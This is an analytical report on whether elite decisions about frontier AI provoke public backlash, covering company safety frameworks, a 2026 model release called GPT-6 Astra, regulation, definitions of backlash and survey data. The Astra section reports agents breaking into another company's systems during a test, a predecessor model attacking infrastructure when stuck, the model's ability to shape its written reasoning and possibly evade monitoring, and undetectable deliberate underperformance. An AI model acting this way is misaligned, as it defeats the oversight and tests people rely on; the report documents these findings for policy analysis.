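# Public contestation of frontier AI decisions, and whether it becomes backlash

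## Who decides on releases, compute limits and safety thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse documents and increasingly operate a computer for its user, whereas older AI software usually did one job, such as reading X-rays. Few companies try to train one, because it takes so many chips and so much electricity and specialist labour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States. Their choices affect people who have no part in making them. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to a hospital's security team and to someone who wants to attack the hospital.

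Company executives, technical experts and a small number of officials make or directly shape decisions about releases, compute limits and safety thresholds. "Elite" is a convenient word for this group, meant here as a neutral description of their position. Whether the public accepts or turns against their decisions depends partly on who makes each decision, what evidence they use, and who could stop them.

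### Three kinds of decision

A release decision is a choice to launch, restrict, delay or withdraw a model. The choice is usually one of degree, since a company can offer the model to a few testers, to paying customers or to everyone, and can block some abilities for some users. The company's leadership decides, based mostly on tests that its own staff run, and the board can overrule it. Governments have some power to intervene, but little of it applies before launch.

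Legislators set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. They are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Engineers estimate the size of a training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training procedure corrects it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the 10²⁵ at which European law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk".

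Compute thresholds are attractive because a company can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed one. But computation is only loosely related to danger, so the evidence for any particular threshold is indirect. Legislatures can change the thresholds, the European Commission can adjust the European one by a delegated act, and the United States Congress could override those set by individual states.

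A safety threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, restrict access or stop. The developer both sets the threshold and judges whether it has reached it. OpenAI uses two definitions of catastrophe. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

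### How a company safety framework works

The published safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in detail, but under each one the company tests what a model can do, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards and then signs off. OpenAI's April 2025 version describes this process most clearly.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, and defines two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

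Testing begins with automated evaluations, for which the company sets indicative scores in advance, and may go on to "deep dives" such as trials by human experts or outside laboratories. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms. Even when a score exceeds the indicative level, the group weighs all the evidence before judging whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff write a further report on the safeguards, and the group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection.

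The group's recommendation is not binding. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without the group's involvement. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases, and OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee has the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. The board can also reverse the leadership's decisions.

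The leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, which go first to the advisory group through the usual process. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to say so publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic can also amend its own rules, and when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

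There is a reasonable case for letting developers amend their own safety commitments, since tests go stale within months and a rule that made sense for the models of 2023 may be useless or harmful for those of 2026. But commitments that developers can amend are weakest when they are hardest to keep. Legal duties have so far led to more disclosure than restraint. OpenAI, for example, undertakes to present material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to the boards concerned and to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days.

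### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI applied this process to a model at the Critical level for the first time. Most of the record comes from OpenAI.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal test results and on expert assessments. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while work that met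 them continued. It also began to monitor every use of the model as an agent (a system that acts through software tools) and said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

OpenAI had already slowed down. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The largest planned run was still on hold. In the same post, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that went further. It was therefore planning to change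 its rules while they were being tested most severely. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, reported two findings. The first was that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. While working on it, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). Company experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the launch, says Astra took 29 hours to break a browser build that turned out to lack some protections, another 12 to adapt the attack to the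 official release, and under 12 to break the operating system.

OpenAI also found that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model stuck on a hard task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. With its production safeguards off, Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

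According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations received the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers were to follow over the coming days. The released version refuses advanced cyber work such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI at first kept those abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company would not give a date for the broad release. OpenAI launched the model two days after publicly declaring it Critical, and had already judged the launch safe in that declaration.

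OpenAI both writes and interprets its instruction to halt, and whether it complied depends on the reading. On a generous reading, the August controls were the required standard, and work that fell short of them did stop. A stricter reader would say that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had specified that standard, since the company has described treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. The published summary of the safeguards sensibly leaves out details that might help attackers, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

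Outside firms took part in the testing. Irregular, a security laboratory, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's in-house tests, which used different targets and set-ups, produced a more alarming result. The company acted on that result, so on this point it was stricter than Irregular's evidence alone would have required. A second firm, Gray Swan, tested resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack an agent.

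The outside evidence most uncomfortable for OpenAI came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which examined whether overseers can trust the reasoning that Astra writes out before it acts. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on that text. Astra could follow instructions about what to put in its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, and the institute concluded that the model has capabilities that could enable it to evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. OpenAI published these reservations with the launch and released the model with the question open. It also conceded that it would probably fail to reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming in tests, which is a serious admission because its thresholds rest on test scores.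 On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's caveats, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The full safeguards report went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided whether the safeguards sufficed. Nobody outside the company had a vote. That includes customers, although Axios relayed OpenAI's warning that the new protections may mistake their legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

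### What public authorities can do

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over models like Astra. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can call on the provider to reduce that risk. It can also call on a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

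A company does not need the Commission's approval to launch, but it must document its case that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI launched Astra a month after the enforcement powers began. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance in Europe, with oversight by the subsidiary's own directors. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts.

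No federal statute in the United States requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can penalise them for breaking it, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. State officials have also used corporate law to influence developers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the two officials obtained in return. The one it considers most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The directors can stop a release, but they still judge for themselves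 what the mission requires.

The federal government's contribution is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and is aptly described in the Associated Press headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could make company claims easier to check, but no court can enforce the accord, and it gives no official the power to block a launch.

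### How far the word "elite" fits

The elite who make decisions about frontier AI do not all want the same things. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board formally had the final say, but employees and investors overruled it, although no framework gave them that role.

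The ordinary process also allows limited dissent by people who have far more influence than an ordinary user, though often less than the public might suppose. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Outside evaluators can state reservations, as the UK institute did, although they depend on the company for access and time. Attorneys general can bargain when a company needs something from them.

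The word better describes how few people hold the final decision. Under the company's own rules, only the leadership and the board can block a launch. After a launch, the Commission can press for a withdrawal in Europe, backed by fines, but no authority in the United States has an equivalent power designed for AI models. Some evaluators, employees or officials may share a citizen's objection to a release, but most of them have no veto either.

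## What counts as contestation and what counts as backlash

People who have no veto over a release can still dislike it, complain to the company, campaign against it or vote for a politician who promises to stop the next one. These reactions differ in what people ask for and whom they ask, so anyone studying whether elite decisions cause backlash has to distinguish them rather than call them all backlash.

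### From opinion to demand

Unfavourable opinion is an attitude, such as the belief that AI companies move too fast. People can hold it for years without acting on it. An ordinary consumer complaint goes a little further, since the customer asks a company to refund a fee or fix a fault in a particular purchase. Contestation means explicitly demanding an explanation, remedy or change from those responsible for a decision.

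The definition rests on a model of accountability from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In this model, an actor, such as an official or an agency, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be legal penalties: a minister may have to resign, or an ombudsman with no power to punish may expose a failure that parliament then acts on. But consequences have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

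By this standard, OpenAI's board and the European Commission are both forums for the company's executives. The public is at best a weak forum, because it acts through journalists whose questions the company can decline to answer. Readers of OpenAI's test report on Astra had no right to a reply, so in Bovens's terms publishing it was transparency, which helps a forum work but does not create one.

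*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes, applies the model to people whom nobody has appointed as a forum. Affected individuals, workers and campaign groups claim that role anyway and demand answers from the companies and authorities that build, use or govern AI. The researchers call this "accountability-seeking". The companies and authorities may comply, concede a little, blame someone else or refuse, so a demand counts as contestation even when it fails.

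Pi and colleagues exclude manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online discussion, because these contain no actionable demand directed at anyone in particular. They also distinguish contestation from "algorithmic resistance", in which people evade or subvert a system. A delivery driver who learns to trick a dispatch algorithm is resisting it, but has not asked its owner for anything.

They draw the boundary with consumer complaint more loosely, including individual complaints such as those about misleading answers from Air Canada's chatbot. This makes sense in a study of how people seek redress, but applied to frontier AI it would treat every refund request as political evidence. A narrower definition works better, in which a complaint becomes contestation when the customer asks the company to justify or change a decision that also affects other people. A dispute can become contestation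 as it goes on. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which turned a dispute over one customer's fare into a question about who is responsible for chatbots in general.

Bovens's model fits less well when people object to something that has not happened yet. He treats accountability as retrospective and consultation about future policy as separate, though he concedes that the line can be thin in practice. Many demands about frontier AI concern the future. Pi and colleagues count two of these as contestation: residents' opposition to data-centre construction and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. This classification is defensible if a company has already chosen a course, because its leaders can explain or abandon the choice. If nobody has decided anything, the demand is closer to what Bovens calls participation.

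### Why majority disapproval can change nothing

An issue is politicised when it moves from the hands of experts or administrators into open political conflict. This can happen without public contestation, as when rival politicians take up an issue few voters have noticed. Contestation can also stay out of politics, as in a lawsuit that the two sides settle privately.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for the way business gets what it wants while an issue stays out of public view. He studied the rules on corporate control, which govern how easily investors can buy and sell whole companies, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter a great deal to an economy, but few voters follow them. Culpepper found that organised managers got to make the rules, more because of their lobbying capacity and legislators'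 deference than because of campaign donations. In the closing chapter, he concludes that managers' disproportionate influence over an issue shrinks as the public cares more about it.

The outcome depends on salience, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they act or vote, as distinct from what they think about it. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters disapprove of how companies release AI models, but only two would change their vote over it. A legislator who sides with the companies risks losing just those two votes, because the other 68 disapprovers will vote on prices, health care or immigration. The legislator could safely ignore the opposition even though a poll would show it to be overwhelming.

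Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that public attention is limited and that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention, which depends largely on media coverage. Referring an issue to a committee of experts also favours business, because companies appoint or employ many of the experts. Applying this to frontier AI is an inference from a different industry, but the conditions look similar, since the questions are technical and companies run most of the tests themselves. Release decisions may be even better protected from public pressure than takeover rules, because managers had to get favourable takeover rules written, whereas an American AI company can launch a model unless a law forbids it.

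Business can win even when the public is paying attention. Culpepper recounts that Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but won one on inheritance tax after business associations argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Governments also still depend on investment during public disputes. In Ireland, the state's bargain with American technology companies survived changes of government and a financial crisis.

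Even so, there is good reason to think public opinion matters once people care about an issue. The political scientist Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying groups, had taken a position. According to the journal American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues on which American companies unite often get a lot of public attention, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist the companies.

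### When contestation becomes backlash

The best-known attempt to define backlash comes from two political scientists, Karen Alter and Michael Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*. They treat it as a distinct form of contentious politics with three necessary elements:

- a "retrograde" objective, meaning a return to a prior social condition;
- extraordinary goals and tactics that challenge "dominant scripts", roughly the accepted ways of doing politics;
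- entry into mainstream public discourse.

Nostalgia, emotional appeals, taboo-breaking and the reshaping of institutions often accompany backlash but are not part of the definition. In a companion article, *Theorizing Backlash Politics* (2020), Zürn and Alter argue that these features intensify a backlash and make serious consequences more likely. They describe three possible outcomes: the backlash may fade, create a lasting new political division, or succeed in returning society to an earlier condition.

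In *Backlash* (2022), Johanna Speyer objects that backlash defined this way is hard to distinguish from forms of resistance scholars had already named, particularly norm contestation, in which people dispute a shared rule. She proposes defining backlash as resistance by an in-group to institutions and their fundamental norms. Her definition would change which AI disputes qualify. Opposition from employees to the way their own company makes decisions could count as backlash, while opposition from townspeople who have never had anything to do with the company probably could not.

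In *Climate policy backlash*, Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found that scholars use the concept of backlash in fragmented and inconsistent ways. They caution against defining it too neatly, because one episode can involve ordinary and extraordinary politics at the same time. This makes Alter and Zürn's second criterion especially hard to apply. A council vote on a building permit is routine, but a wave of such votes against an industry that the national government is promoting may not be.

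The requirement that backlash seek a return to the past matters most for AI, because opponents often want to stop something that does not exist yet, such as the next training run. Read literally, the requirement excludes them. A town that keeps out a data centre, for example, preserves its current condition. A looser reading could include the residents, on the grounds that they want to return to a time when they controlled their land or electricity was cheaper. But people can describe almost any objection as a wish for the time before the thing they object to, so the looser reading would not help distinguish backlash from other contestation.

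Other definitions do not require backlash to seek a return to an earlier society. *Backlash to Climate Policy* (Patterson, 2023) defines it as an abrupt and forceful negative reaction by a significant number of actors who seek to reverse a policy, often by breaking established procedures and norms. Tao and Ryan (2025), who study opposition to environmental policy, also cite work by the political scientist Eric Patashnik in which backlash may aim only to hinder a policy's effectiveness or expansion. A 2019 European Parliament resolution on women's rights, which David Paternotte quotes in a discussion of the term, defines backlash even more broadly, to include simply maintaining an unequal status quo.

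For frontier AI, a workable middle position is that backlash has to aim at reversing an established course. A course is established once someone with authority has adopted it and begun to act on it, as with a law in force, a model in use or a funded building programme. A demand to halt something new meets this condition only if it would undo such a course. The call to pause AI development meets it because companies were already building larger models, even though a pause would not have brought back a world without such models.

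Backlash here means contestation that enters mainstream politics, seeks to reverse an established course and challenges the usual way of deciding. This definition is looser than Alter and Zürn's, so more episodes can qualify as backlash. An episode that meets both definitions is stronger evidence of backlash than one that meets only the looser definition.

### Five test cases

The definitions give clear answers for some cases and leave others dependent on details.

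| Case | Is it contestation? | Is it backlash? |
|---|---|---|
| Users demand an old model back | Yes, if they ask the company to justify or reverse the withdrawal | No, while it remains a dispute between a company and its customers |
| A town bans a data centre | Yes, if residents demanded the ban from the council or the developer | Not alone, but it can be part of one |
| Insiders publish an open letter | Yes, if it puts a demand to named decision-makers | Not alone, though it comes closest on Speyer's definition |
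| A poll is hostile and nobody acts | No | No |
| Someone attacks an executive | Not in itself | No, unless it belongs to a wider political movement |

Users who want an old model back, as many did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, fit the "retrograde" criterion better than almost anyone else in the debate, because they want exactly what they had before and often feel nostalgic about it. But they have no presence in mainstream politics and do not challenge the company's right to decide, so nostalgia alone is a poor sign of backlash.

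Whether a ban like the town's counts as contestation or backlash depends heavily on scale and method. A council that refuses a permit after a public hearing is following normal procedure. If many towns do the same to overturn a national policy, and candidates campaign on it, the case for calling it backlash is much stronger.

An attack on an executive lacks what makes contestation a form of accountability-seeking, because the attacker gives nobody the chance to explain, justify or change a decision. It is an extraordinary tactic, and news coverage would put it into mainstream discourse at once, but one person's crime is poor evidence of what the public thinks. Damage to property should be classified with the same care. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam.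 If the activists also made demands, those demands could count as contestation whatever one thinks of the method.

### The claim in five steps

The claim that elite decisions about frontier AI produce backlash contains five smaller claims, and people often wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence for all five.

1. **A small group decides.** Evidence that legislatures, courts or the public routinely block or rewrite these decisions before they take effect would refute this. Disagreement within the elite would not, because a divided group can still be a small one.

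2. **The public disagrees with what the group decides.** General worry about AI does not establish this. Surveys would have to describe an actual decision, with its costs and benefits, and find that most people would have chosen differently. The step fails if they support the decision, or if their answers swing so much with the wording that they have no settled view to disagree with.

3. **Disagreement becomes organised demands.** The step fails if hostile opinion stays in the polls, with no growth in campaign groups, lawsuits, petitions or candidates who take up the issue. It also fails if organisations grow just as fast where the public is content, since something other than disagreement would then be driving them.

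4. **The demands are aimed at those decisions and their makers.** Evidence that campaigners want something else, such as lower electricity bills, would refute this. A telling sign would be a campaign that ends when a developer moves its building, although no company has changed how it releases models or sets safety thresholds.

5. **The demands last and force changes.** If they disappear within weeks, or if the decision-makers wait them out, the step fails. It also fails if companies change course for reasons of their own. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed a break-in by its own agents and its own test results, so it would take further evidence to credit them to public pressure.

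Durability in the last step can mean that hostile opinion lasts, that organisation lasts, or that the concessions won last. One can last without the others. A campaign group may dissolve after winning a law that stays in force for decades, and people may still dislike a technology long after they stop fighting it.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain is less certain than any single step. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the steps before it, all five would hold in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The causes may also run in the opposite direction, because campaigners or politicians sometimes organise first and persuade the public afterwards. Hostile polls are then a result of the organised demands.

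### The rival explanation

Hostile polls, bans on data centres and candidates who promise more bans could all occur even if few people object to how companies release their models. The rival explanation is that people are angry about visible local effects, such as a building, its noise or a higher electricity bill, rather than about release decisions.

A plausible reason is that some harms are easier to contest than others. Pi and colleagues found that contestation tended to win some remedy for the people affected when the harm was well documented and could be traced to a particular actor. Harms spread across many actors were harder to contest. Residents know where a data centre will be built and which officials can refuse the permit. Someone who worries about a model's ability to attack computer systems may have no injury to show, and in the United States can find no official with the power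 to block the launch.

Luccioni and LaCroix point out that when people protest against AI, it is often unclear which technology they oppose. Vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, left graffiti about burning data centres, and posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that treating all of this as "AI" draws attention away from the people and companies responsible. Their article argues from examples and does not count protesters' demands, so it shows that targets are mixed but not how often protesters overlook the decision-makers.

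A local target can also be a deliberate choice. Companies need data centres to train and run their models, and a building permit is one of the few decisions in the process that ordinary citizens can stop. Pi and colleagues found that when one route is blocked, people often reframe their challenge and try another. Pi and colleagues also treat opposition to data centres as contestation of AI itself, which is inconsistent with the rival explanation. A protest outside a planning office does not show which explanation is right, because the crowd may include both people worried about their water supply and people who want to slow down AI.

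Timing, place and the terms of settlement are better evidence of what people are angry about. Anger about frontier AI decisions should rise after a controversial release or a weakened safety rule, and appear even in towns with no data centre nearby. Anger about local effects should follow planning applications and electricity bills, and fade when the developer moves away or offers better terms. If groups that had won their local fight went on to demand a say in which models companies release, that would count heavily against the explanation that their anger was about local effects.

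## What publics want from frontier AI, and where experts differ

Many Americans are uneasy about AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026 and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. In May, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These answers don't show whether the respondents would have stopped a given launch, or what they would give up to have a safer one. To test the second step of the backlash claim, that the public disagrees with what a small group decides, researchers have to ask people to choose between courses of action.

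### Experts are more hopeful but also want regulation

In the best-known comparison of expert and public views, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The gap was wider on work, where 73% of experts and 23% of adults expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

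In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, so the expert results describe only the people who replied.

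Few of these experts are likely to have any say in a release, and their views differ. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), Pew reported that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. Men were also much more optimistic than women. The 56% figure would probably have been different with another mix of employers or of men and women.

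Experts and the public disagree about how much good AI will do, but their views on regulation are similar. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. Most of both groups also lacked confidence in companies (59% of adults and 55% of experts). A company that wants to regulate itself therefore cannot count on most experts for support.

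The public tends to expect less from AI than experts do but worries about it more, so its pessimism does not seem to come from an exaggerated idea of what AI will soon be able to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, summarises a project in which experts and members of the public forecast AI's progress. On questions about capabilities, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9% of cases. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

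### A forced choice between safety and innovation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg, two political scientists at Swedish universities, ran an experiment to test which goals people would put first. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the experiment, which included 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features that the researchers vary at random. Someone who picks a small flat in the city centre over a large one in the suburbs shows that location matters to them without having to put a number on it. In this experiment the packages were proposals for regulating AI, each with three features:

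- the objective, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation;
- the rule-maker, either government authorities or technology firms;
- the level of the rules, national or international.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A short passage before each set of three described benefits and risks. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Because the features varied at random, safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come with government or international rules. So if people chose safety proposals more often, the objective itself must have been the reason.

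People chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, by 12.5 percentage points. One proposal in every pair had to win, so the two success rates are equally far from 50%, at about 56% for safety proposals and about 44% for innovation proposals.

Those shares understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective and one of them had to win anyway. If *s* is the percentage choosing safety in the other 57% of pairs, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *s* = 56.25, so people chose safety about 61% of the time when the objectives differed. This is an average over choices, so it could mean that 61% of people always choose safety or that everyone leans slightly towards it.

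The preference is clear but moderate. People also tended to choose whichever proposal came first on the screen, which won 55.8% of the time, so the order of the proposals mattered nearly as much as their objective. Random assignment keeps this tendency from distorting the other results. People gave even the less popular options average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not reject innovation.

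The other two preferences were much weaker. People chose proposals with government rules 2.9 points more often than those with industry rules, and favored international rules over national ones by the same margin. In pairs where the rule-maker differed, this means people chose the government option roughly 52 or 53 times in 100. On workplace AI, people had no clear preference between government and companies.

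Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. Among the elite, the gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and the preference for government over companies was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and their elite group is a poor proxy for executives at companies such as OpenAI. Still, the smaller gap is consistent with the idea that decision-makers come from a part of society that cares less about safety, while the stronger preference for government does not fit the idea that well-off people want industry to regulate itself.

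The researchers conclude that the American approach, which they characterise as innovation-led, private and national, is badly out of step with what citizens want. Their results for the United States imply that Americans would choose a proposal of that kind about 40% of the time, and an international one with government rules and safety as its objective about 60% of the time. The mismatch is real, but the researchers' phrase "systematic misalignment" is a little strong for an approach that Americans would still choose two times in five. The experiment also tested views on the broad direction of regulation, not on whether a company should release a particular model.

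### Where the preference weakens

The results vary widely around the seven-country average. The table shows the gaps Lundgren and Tallberg found, in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
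| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

In China and India, people preferred safety to innovation by only one to three points. These gaps are statistically significant only if the researchers drop the survey weights, which make the samples resemble the population. In India, some respondents with little education count for as many as 17 people, which makes the estimate noisy. But even if the gaps are real, they are small. The researchers suggest that people in less developed countries care more about growth.

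Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies. Chinese respondents strongly preferred government rules and wanted them to be national, while Americans had no preference between national and international rules. People in China and the United States, which lead the AI industry, may have more to lose from international limits.

Other surveys also find wide differences between countries. According to Stanford HAI, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Overall, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said the products made them nervous, so some must have held both views. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous, although optimism had grown since 2022 in Germany, France and Great Britain.

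Trust in regulators varies even more. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%. This may explain why Americans in the conjoint experiment leaned only slightly towards government rules. Many may want somebody to restrain the companies but doubt that the government would do it well. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

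Claims about what "the public" wants from frontier AI therefore need to specify a country. An American company's release reaches people in Bangalore and São Paulo as well as Ohio, and the evidence that people would want the company to put safety first is much weaker in some of these places than in others.

### Tests before an AI system goes into use

Requiring a system to pass a test before anyone can use it is closer to a release decision. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 American adults on such a proposal in the summer of 2025. The programme, at the University of Maryland, briefs people and presents arguments from both sides before asking their view, so its surveys are unusually useful for finding out whether support holds up against opposing arguments.

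Under the proposal, the government or an approved independent body would test new AI programs for legal compliance, security and bias, and a program that failed "would not be approved for general use". In the end, 79% of people supported it and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats, but only 63% among independents, who were the least likely to have heard much about AI.

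People read ten arguments, five on each side, and an opposing argument came last. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing one convincing. Many people evidently found both sides convincing, which illustrates how readily survey respondents say yes. But the case for testing persuaded them more strongly. At least a third found each supporting argument very convincing, while no more than a quarter said the same of any opposing one. The most persuasive objection was that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. Steven Kull, the programme's director, said in a release from CISSM, a research centre at the university, that the public was wary of regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

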